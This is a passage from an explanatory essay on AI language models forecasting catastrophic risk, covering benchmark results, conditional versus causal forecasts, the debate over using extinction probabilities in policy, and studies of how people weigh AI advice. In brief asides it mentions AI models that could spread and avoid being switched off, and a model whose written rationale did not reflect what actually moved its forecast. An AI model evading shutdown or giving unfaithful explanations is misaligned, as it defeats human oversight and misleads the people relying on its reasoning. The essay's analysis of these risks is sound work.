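Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed results. Naming the country and start date raised the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39, but we can't tell from this test whether the better models understood epidemics or remembered how the pandemic went in each country. For measles, the correlation at 20 weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08. Memory is less likely to explain that change, because the added sentence said only that the series tracked a communicable disease, without naming the disease, place or year.

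For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked about the episodes directly. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s from a prompt with only a general description of the data. It correctly raised the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but gave this almost no weight. It continued with "But following the trend..." and its medians were about seven million times too high.

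More reasoning didn't fix the problem either. Among the 11 models that reason by default, the correlation at H7 was −0.56, which isn't significant with so few models. When three leading models repeated some of the measles forecasts with extended reasoning, their long-range scores barely changed.

Asking for percentiles didn't cause the errors, which also appeared in a separate experiment where versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued each series of numbers directly. On the simulated epidemics, the chat-trained version had at least ten times the error of the untuned version on 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. On straight-line series without a crash, no gap this large occurred at the longest horizon. Both larger size and chat training therefore seem to increase the error, at least in this model family.

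### Why yes-or-no questions hide the error

More capable models still did better on FBSim's yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy. If the question is whether the treasury will exceed 500 coins, a forecaster who expects 600 and one who expects 12,800 both answer yes and get the same score. Merrill and colleagues confirmed this effect of the question format by converting the models' percentile forecasts into yes-or-no probabilities, which changed the correlation from −0.51 to +0.50 on the quantities that can collapse.

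Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, so its leaderboard would not show this problem. AIRO's catastrophe questions are also yes-or-no, so the inverse result is not evidence that AIRO's forecasts will get worse as its models improve. The result would matter more for forecasts of how many people an epidemic will kill or how much money cyberattacks will cost.

A model can outperform weaker models and still forecast poorly, however. Nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely had an average Brier score of 0.205 at H1 but 0.264 at H7, which is worse than always answering 50%. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their long-range errors came from poor forecasting. People may not do better. In a pilot with ten participants, the average human forecast of future quantities was no more accurate than spreading the probability evenly over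 the available ranges.

### "If X happens" and "if we bring X about"

A government usually wants to know what a policy would cause, which is different from what is likely to be true if the policy passes. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion if the United States passed a pause on frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause itself only a 1.5% chance. Its explanation was that Congress would pass a pause only after a shock, which would probably also bring heavy damage, and not that the pause would cause disasters.

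It is easy to reproduce these numbers with a pause that has no effect at all. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a shock. A pause follows 40% of shocks and otherwise has a 0.3% chance. A disaster has a 75% chance if there is a shock and a 7% chance if there isn't, whether or not there is a pause. Then:

- the chance of a pause is 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.003 ≈ 1.5%;
- about 80% of pauses follow a shock, so the chance of a disaster if a pause happens is 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 7% ≈ 62%;
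- without a pause, a shock is unlikely, and the chance of a disaster is about 8%.

But if someone could impose a pause regardless of events, the chance of a disaster would be 0.03 × 75% + 0.97 × 7% ≈ 9%, the same as if they had prevented one. Statisticians write the probability of *Y* when *X* is observed as P(*Y* | *X*), and the probability of *Y* when someone imposes *X* as P(*Y* | do(*X*)). Anyone who mistook the forecasts of 62% with a pause and 8% without one for the effects of a policy would oppose a pause, even though imposing it would not change the risk.

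FutureSearch's remedy is to tell the model to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision. The company thinks this works when a single decision-maker supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. These conditions fit a charity awarding a grant but not Congress, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed its own example. It also hasn't published a test of the method's causal accuracy.

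Another approach is to divide a causal question into many conditional ones. Institute staff suggested to Astral Codex Ten that a model could make a forecast for every combination of the relevant background facts, then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to work through but feasible for an AI. The method fails if nobody thinks to include the fact that matters, and it requires a model that is good at conditional forecasts.

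The evidence on how well models forecast combinations of events is discouraging, though some of it is old. The institute had already tried conditional questions with people in *Conditional Trees*, for which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to link events into simplified networks to find the most informative questions about AI risk. When Karger and colleagues gave 2024's models questions about pairs of events, such as whether both would happen, the best model scored 0.130 and superforecasters scored 0.076 (lower is better). The superforecasters hadn't answered these questions directly. The researchers had multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were unrelated, which should understate their skill. The gap of 0.054 was still twice as large as on ordinary questions.

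In the institute's later test, models apparently did worse on conditional questions because they did not fully understand the concept. In 2026 the institute's staff still thought models were worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and they expected gradual improvement. A new benchmark was still in preparation, so the conditional forecasts on the AIRO dashboard currently depend on an untested skill.

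### Changing one thing in a saved game

Researchers can score causal forecasts in Freeciv. Lee and colleagues copied saved games, switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and played on. All nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change, but the gains were small, at most 0.062 Brier points. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary forecasts and 0.360 on forecasts for the new republics, which is much worse than always answering 50%.

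In *CivWorldBench*, an independent team (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on a larger scale. The team made 11 kinds of change to saved Freeciv games, including to treasuries, cities and diplomatic attitudes, as well as placebo changes with little or no relevant effect. Most of the 11 models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but all of them predicted its size less accurately than a forecaster who always predicts no change. On a scale where that forecaster scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine of the others scored near or below −0.3.

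The models mostly overreacted. Opus 5 was among the better models at telling real changes from placebos, yet its forecasts moved about 88% as far after a placebo as after a real change. AIRO's models raised their risk estimates when they assumed faster AI progress, so a useful check would be to measure how far those estimates move under an assumption that shouldn't matter.

### Does skill at Freeciv carry over?

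Lee and colleagues accept that skill at forecasting Freeciv games may not transfer to the real world, because the game's rules are fixed and its computer players follow simple programs. Real governments and companies learn and adapt, sometimes in response to the forecast itself.

Comparisons with real forecasting give modest support for the idea that some skill in simulated worlds transfers to the real one. Thirty models' Brier scores on FBSim correlated at 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, though the correlation fell from 0.63 at H1 to 0.17 at H5 before recovering. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between their benchmark and real forecasting leaderboards, but each comes from only four to six models. With five models, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.79 about one time in nine. Their pooled correlation of 0.73 is more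 reliable, but it may simply reflect general ability, since the benchmark correlates about as strongly (0.76) with a general measure of AI ability.

Astral Codex Ten makes a narrower argument for using the game. The world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but accuracy may fall by a similar amount in both when moving from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. This is plausible, but the drop could be larger or smaller in the real world. Models know much more about real politics than about Freeciv's code, which should help them, but real policies share many more hidden causes with the outcomes they are supposed to affect.

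The finding about growth and collapse doesn't depend on this argument, because it also appeared for measles, COVID-19 and house prices. It could easily apply to AI, where capabilities and investment have grown quickly and might stop growing. Forecasters have so far underestimated AI progress, which seems to favor extrapolating the growth. But a good record during the growth would not show who is right about 2050, since the extrapolator in the treasury example also does best until the collapse.

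When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol analytical tools and a manual of Freeciv's rules, with patterns from 447 other games, the score of its causal forecasts on the size of effects rose from −0.60 to +0.13. This help is the hardest thing to reproduce in forecasts of AI catastrophe, because forecasters have no such manual for the real world and no other worlds to learn from.

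## The dispute over whether such probabilities should guide policy

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting how often similar things have happened, by deriving it from a trusted model of the process, or by relying on judgement backed by a good record. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI, which leaves the estimates with too little support for governments to use. In a new preface to the essay, reissued in October 2026, they write that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

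Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan even advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. But they want the probabilities used in public policy to be justified as well as accurate. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly has to explain the restriction to the people it disadvantages, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Even an accurate forecast could fail this test if nobody could explain how it was reached.

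### Past frequencies

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The choice of similar drivers, called the reference class, might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate, but the choice of reference class can change an estimate of human extinction risk by a factor of a thousand.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humanity has survived to estimate a limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the yearly risk is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, our species would have had only a 10% chance of lasting the 200,000 years it has, so the natural risk is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers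 the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

The two likely limits are about 0.11% and 0.011% per century, but they cover only dangers that our ancestors also faced. The record for newer dangers is too short to set a useful limit. By the same 10% standard, 81 years of survival with nuclear weapons rule out only yearly risks above 2.8%.

A forecaster who based an initial estimate on the other human species that our ancestors probably drove to extinction might start with a probability of human extinction in the tens of per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as bases for such estimates, because none of them is evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

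An AI forecaster can try many more reference classes than a person can in the same time, and report how much the estimate varies between them. That variation would be a useful measure of ignorance, but it wouldn't show which class is right. Averaging the estimates wouldn't solve the problem, because the average would still depend on which classes were included.

Survival is also a biased record, because only survivors can examine it. If a species always needed 200,000 years to develop science, every species that dated its own fossils would find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous its world. The length of the record would then be no guide to the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the assumption of a fixed time is too rigid. They point out that some people in Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread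 in Europe and western Asia. If science can arrive early by luck, most species that develop it in a dangerous world will do so early and have short records, so our long record is some evidence against a high risk. In their simplest model, where science has the same chance of arriving each year, correcting for the bias raises the limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at most.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a machine would need the same correction for this bias if the danger affected its ability to make the estimate. This applies to today's AI forecasters, which exist only because no earlier catastrophe stopped people from building them.

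### Models of the process

Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid impact as an example of an extinction risk that scientists can calculate. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the pattern to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

Estimates of other natural risks are less precise. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause extinction. This hundredfold range for a physical process suggests that the risk from AI is more uncertain than natural risks only in degree.

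But it is a large difference of degree. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people would lose control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes closer to that question by analysing how a failure could become a permanent catastrophe. In one illustrative sequence, six barriers have to fail: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally preservation or recovery.

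This analysis doesn't produce a probability. The pathway scores have no agreed scale, the pathways overlap, and nobody has measured how often the barriers would fail. To see how much that matters, suppose each barrier has the same chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed.

| Chance that each barrier fails | Chance that all six fail |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 11.8% |

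Few people could defend an estimate of 50% against someone who said 30% or 70%, yet changing all six estimates from 30% to 70% raises the result 160-fold. That range is wider than the gap between the 0.12% given by the sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration and AIRO's 12.3%. It is also easy to forget that each estimate should assume the earlier barriers have already failed. If a race between states would bring down all six barriers together, a 50% chance that each one fails could mean a 50% chance that they all do.

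An AI forecaster can supply the six percentages, but they would be judgements, and multiplying them would only make them look like a model. Sienicki and Sienicki propose narrower quantities that researchers could measure, such as the chance of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time, or of stopping it after detection. AI forecasters could build a track record on such questions, though Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the results might not apply to much more capable systems.

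### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a good model may contain a mistake, and for very small risks the chance of a mistake can matter more than the model's answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument about its probability being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A report that puts a risk at one in a billion is giving only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the risk would then be 1%. The total is

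0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues' own example is milder. They put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong, which gives a total of about one in a million.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. One key paper used an argument with about 30 steps to put the yearly risk of producing a form of matter that could destroy the planet at under two in a billion. A 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3%. The safety case did treat the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without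 correcting for survivorship bias, and the collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed the flaw. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody could have known that in advance.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. It suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety argument is wrong, and treats that chance as the main part of the upper limit on the risk. An upper limit of 1% is very different from an estimate of 1%, because an experiment can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

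AI forecasts of catastrophe are much higher than one in a billion, so the formula affects them less. The table assumes a 10% chance that the reasoning behind each forecast is wrong.

| Original forecast | Total if the risk is then 0.1% | Total if the risk is then 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 0.85% (Noah Predict) | 0.78% | 1.8% |
| 12.3% (AIRO) | 11.1% | 12.1% |

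The correction either leaves the sceptics' forecast unchanged or raises it ninefold, depending on a number nobody can calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who makes this correction is guessing, because no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. They are right, but a guess can still be informative, since the results in both columns rule out a probability of one in a billion.

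The formula applies only to forecasts made on the assumption that the reasoning behind them is sound. A superforecaster who says 0.38% may already have allowed for being wrong, in which case applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. Developers could check an AI forecaster by asking it for the three inputs separately and comparing the formula's result with its overall forecast. They should also reconsider Platt scaling, because it makes small probabilities smaller, while allowing for doubt about the argument usually makes very small ones larger.

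Independent arguments reduce the problem. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons for thinking them harmless, each meant to hold even if the others failed. Agreement among several AI forecasters provides much less protection because their errors are strongly correlated.

### Judgement and what a machine's rationale adds

The remaining basis for such forecasts is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The written rationales didn't help Narayanan and Kapoor choose between these estimates. One participant imagined AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and killing everyone by accident. Another thought AI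 might look for resources in space and leave people alone. A forecaster's good record can't settle the matter either, because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score.

They suspect that the numbers are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In 2024 they also expected published medians to become anchors for later estimates. Most of Kauk's 241 models gave answers close to 10%, which is roughly what one would expect if such anchoring had occurred. Language models have no careers or social circles of their own to protect, but they learned from text written by people who do.

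An AI forecaster's written rationale, like those on AIRO's dashboard, may not show what produced the forecast. In the fake date tests, DeepSeek's forecasts changed with the date even when its explanations did not seem to depend on the date.

Running the same model with and without one piece of evidence, as AIRO could do with news articles, would show more clearly how much a forecast depends on that evidence. If removing a single disputed paper lowered the forecast from 6% to 2%, policymakers would know to focus their debate on that paper. The comparison would not show whether either figure was right, but it would make the model's judgement easier to audit, which would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation.

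According to The Irish Times, the philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She contrasts nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200 with the tournament's 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Some of that gap comes from the different deadlines and thresholds. Yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to justify if the forecasts carry no information. She also objects that forecasts can frighten people, who may then fail to act or hand power to those who promise safety, and she thinks this increases the risk.

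Harford says people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation. He gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who prospered by advertising his successes. He also wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures is a way to avoid serious discussion of AI. These are good reasons to be suspicious of forecasters' motives, but governments still have to decide what to do.

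### The case for using rough numbers

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that one-off events can have probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they say the evidence for these particular numbers is too weak. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?* takes a position in between, accepting the percentages as long as everyone reads them as degrees of confidence and not as lottery odds.

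Many defenders of using these probabilities reply that governments can't avoid them. Suppose a government would normally spend up to $1 million to save a life, but refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure certain to prevent a disaster that would kill 100 million people. Unless it has another reason for refusing, it is acting as if the disaster had less than a 1-in-100,000 chance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials, but waiting was as much a decision as launching.

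Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this kind themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader objected that the same uncertainty should keep them from being confident of that too. They answered that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This rule is reasonable for most laws but less convincing here, because people who might die in a catastrophe could also reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible.

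Words such as "negligible" are also vague. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave very different meanings to common expressions of probability. It then imagines two people, one who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first person gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened.

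These figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the first person's total. The error supports the reply's argument, because nobody could have found it if the first person had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worrying".

Giving a probability as a number doesn't remove every misunderstanding, however, because people who know exactly what the number means can still disagree about whether it is high. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her p(doom) of 15% as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call a figure optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

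Rough numbers can rank risks when the gaps between the risks are large. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower figure implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the highest natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider possible. Either number could be off by a factor of two and the nuclear risk would still be larger. Ranking AI against engineered pandemics is much harder, because forecasters' estimates of each risk differ by more than the two risks probably do.

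According to the Metaculus reply, forecasts are also useful because they show change. On 15 December 2021 the site's forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators were still saying Russia wouldn't invade. This is good evidence for forecasts of wars that are weeks away, when troop movements are visible, but weak evidence for forecasts of extinction, where it is much less clear which news should change the forecast.

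### A pause and a pandemic plan

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose a one-year pause on frontier AI would cost $10 trillion and reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a twentieth, and that the government values a life at $1 million. These inputs are invented, but the forecasts in the table come from the tournament.

| Risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected lives saved | Value |
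|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | 12 million | $12 trillion |
| 12% (AI experts' upper quartile) | 50 million | $50 trillion |

The pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 2.4%, so the choice depends on which group the government believes. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that risks of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies. That is true of cheap precautions, but only the 17% risk would justify the pause. AIRO's forecast doesn't settle the matter, because its dashboard doesn't forecast how many people the average catastrophe would kill. If the pause reduced AIRO's 12.3% risk of catastrophe by a twentieth, that average would have to exceed 1.6 billion for the pause to be worthwhile.

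By contrast, governments don't need to settle the dispute about AI before paying for pandemic preparedness. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay in AI as Normal Technology, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, cites a 2019 estimate that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. At $2 for everyone in the world, that is $16.6 billion a year. Suppose a natural pandemic that would kill 50 million people has a 1% chance each year, and preparation would save a tenth of them. Preparation would then save an average of 50,000 lives a year at $332,000 each, well within the $1 million limit even if AI adds no risk. If AI doubled the chance of such a pandemic, the cost per life would fall to $166,000.

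The value placed on future people can matter more than the probability. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates that extinction would mean the loss of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, assuming that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for 1.6 million years. If each of those years is worth even $10,000, the benefits of the pause exceed its cost at any risk above about 1 in 800,000, and all three forecasts in the table are above that threshold.

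Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, but the two sides disagree about whether to believe those claims. Ord and colleagues have a better answer to the worry that any far-fetched danger could justify banning anything. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and without a plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. Likewise, if the pause were as likely to raise the risk by a twentieth as to lower it by that much, no forecast of extinction could justify it, however much the future was worth.

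A low forecast can also mislead a government if the forecaster expects regulation. Suppose the risk is 20% without regulation and 2% with it, and regulation has a 90% chance. The correct overall forecast is 3.8%. A government that took this as a reason not to regulate would raise the risk to 20%. Scientists can avoid this problem for an asteroid by giving the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers points out that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

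### Ranges, scenarios and robust policies

Giving a government a range instead of a single number at least shows it whether the disagreement affects its decision. If the pause cost $1 trillion, it would break even at a risk of 0.24%. All three forecasts in the table are higher than that, so the government would not need to choose between them. If the pause cost $10 trillion, the break-even point would fall within the range, and the government would need another rule. One option is to minimise the worst possible regret. Pausing would waste about $8 trillion if the superforecasters are right, while not pausing would forgo about $40 trillion if the risk is 12%, so this rule favours the pause. Its weakness is that anyone can tip the decision towards a pause by supplying a high enough estimate.

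Scenarios describe how events might unfold but don't estimate their likelihood. Harford prefers them where even an accurate probability would leave planners unprepared, and Breakthrough Journal similarly recommends examining the pathways to disaster. A scenario in which criminals steal a model's weights shows a government which buildings and networks to protect, but not how much of its budget to spend on them. A vivid story can also make an improbable event seem likely. Scenarios therefore work best together with probabilities, as the Metaculus reply also suggests.

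Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends making society more resilient and treating the reduction of uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. Pandemic preparedness fits this approach well. But the requirement that a policy help even at negligible risk excludes any measure whose only benefit is preventing an AI catastrophe. One reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. A government that adopted only policies meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement might be badly underprepared if the risk were 12%.

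People who disagree about the probability may still agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, for example, would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI models could spread and avoid being switched off. If we treat their estimate as a risk of extinction and keep the other assumptions, the pause is worth about $0.4 trillion to them today and would be worth about $4 trillion after such a finding. The worried group, whose estimate is 20% or more, would pay far more in either case. Both groups could therefore agree now to a pause costing up to $4 trillion that would begin only if evaluators reported that result.

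## How decision-makers pick and choose among forecasts

A government that agrees to act at a certain level of risk still has to choose which forecast to use. Suppose a law would restrict frontier AI once the risk of catastrophe passed 5%, or 10% in a more permissive version. Most models in Kauk's survey produced estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The lowest of these estimates would trigger neither version of the law and the highest would trigger both, so an official could determine whether the restrictions take effect by choosing the model.

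### Where the choice comes in

Choosing the deadline gives a decision-maker as much freedom as choosing the model. AIRO's panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, and a minister could truthfully quote any of these. Asking about "extinction" instead of "catastrophe" would lower the number further.

Even an official who uses one model and one wording can ask repeatedly and choose among the answers. If a model's answers follow a bell curve with the spread that Kauk found, about one in ten falls below 5% and one in ten above 15%. Someone who asks ten times has roughly a two in three chance of getting at least one answer below 5%, and the same chance of getting at least one above 15%.

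Officials can have honest reasons for choosing one forecast over another. A government planning a five-year programme has a good reason to quote the 2030 figure, and some models forecast better than others. But officials who see the numbers before they choose can pick the one that suits them.

Decision-makers can also pick from within a single forecast. If an adviser says that the risk is probably 1% but has a one in five chance of being 10%, the overall risk is 2.8%. An official who plans for 1% has ignored most of that risk.

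Decision-makers can also adopt only part of a recommendation but cite the forecast for the whole. Suppose a forecaster estimates that incident reporting and independent testing together would cut a risk from 6% to 2%, with nearly all of the benefit coming from the testing. A government could introduce only the reporting, which is cheaper, and still cite the 2% estimate.

Officials may also decide first and look for a supporting forecast later. One way to detect this is to ask what probability would have changed their decision. If they would have made the same decision at 1% and at 15%, the forecast played no part in it.

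AI forecasters make all of this easier because they can produce many forecasts quickly. *Telling the Future* argues that the real challenge may now be using forecasts rather than making them accurate, since a decision-maker needs to know why an event is likely and what would change its probability. An AI can answer dozens of such questions in an afternoon, which is useful, but each answer also gives the decision-maker another number to choose from.

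### What counts as intolerable

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the expert study that put 18 of 24 AI risks above 10% by 2030, notes that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably make precautions mandatory. But it describes 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, "not an objective threshold", and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The estimate for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it isn't clear whether that risk is above 10%.

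The choice of threshold matters even more once governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. All 24 risks would still be intolerable at a threshold of 5%, but five would be at 10% and none at 15%, since the highest estimate is 12%.

The definition of catastrophe matters just as much, because an event can qualify by causing either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. At the rate Americans reported for 2025, losses from cybercrime alone would reach $100 billion in about five years. Severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy, would also qualify. According to the study, these thresholds may not be equivalent, and lasting authoritarian rule might belong in the same category as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

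Using a single 10% cutoff for catastrophes of every size can also put risks in the wrong order. The study compares its results with those of forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths and estimated a 0.01–0.35% chance of one by 2030. The cutoff would make a 10% chance of a million deaths intolerable but not a 0.35% chance of 800 million, even though the expected death toll is 100,000 for the first and 2.8 million for the second.

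Others left out most of these qualifications when they reported the results. MIT Sloan announced that catastrophic AI risks were "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities, or of harm that "could kill millions", at one in five, although the experts' estimates also covered disasters that kill nobody.

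The University of Queensland (2026) reported at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. The researchers had not asked for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe. If we take the separate estimates at face value, that chance is at least 21.5%, the largest of them. It would be 85% if 18 of the risks had a 10% chance each and were independent. They are not independent (an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon would count under at least two of them), so the experts' answers are compatible with a very wide range of overall probabilities. A campaigner could cite the study for a figure of 85%, while a sceptic cites it for 10%.

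### How people respond to AI advice

In the following experiments, people changed their estimates quite readily when an AI disagreed with them, though they had no reason to want a particular answer. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's judgement of whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their estimates. On average, they revised them by seven percentage points towards the advice. Their estimates barely changed when the advice confirmed a confident belief, and changed most when it contradicted one.

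Participants who were nearly certain whether a stranger in a photograph was over 21 changed their estimates more after seeing the AI's advice than those who were unsure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, usually implies the opposite. If the AI is three times as likely to answer "over 21" when that is true as when it is false, that answer should raise an estimate of 50% to 75%, but an estimate of 5% only to about 14%. The pattern was the same whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. If people treat catastrophe forecasts in the same way, a minister who thinks the risk is close to zero might be easier to move than one who is unsure. But the finding may not apply to ministers, whose budgets and careers can depend on their judgments in a way that participants' did not.

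In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) used a task closer to government. Playing city managers, 69 people on a university course forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant, then saw advice and gave a final forecast. The researchers had set all the advice beforehand and only labelled it as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from the city's own AI, and 0.55 each to advice from a personal AI assistant and from a human expert. The margins of error overlap heavily, and another way of measuring the weights reverses the order, so there is no good evidence that people trusted either kind of adviser more. With a weight of 0.55, someone who thought the risk of catastrophe was 1% and then saw AIRO's 12.3% would end at about 7%, which is above a 5% trigger but below a 10% one.

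Many participants never saw advice that took effort to get. In ten rounds, they had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's forecast. Twenty of the 69 never saw it, and only three saw it every time. Some tried and ran out of time, but when the code had four characters, participants didn't try in almost half the rounds. Ignoring a forecast may therefore be a more common problem than rejecting it.

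Liu and Sinchaisri also show why human advisers may start to distort their own numbers. Participants who saw two AI forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first estimate, 0.37 to the city's system and 0.28 to the personal assistant. Suppose a minister and an adviser both think a risk is 10%, and the adviser knows that the minister's chatbot will forecast 4%. If the minister gives the adviser the city system's weight and the chatbot the personal assistant's, the adviser would have to say 14.5% to keep the minister at 10%. If the minister then didn't consult the chatbot, the exaggerated advice would raise the minister's estimate to about 13%.

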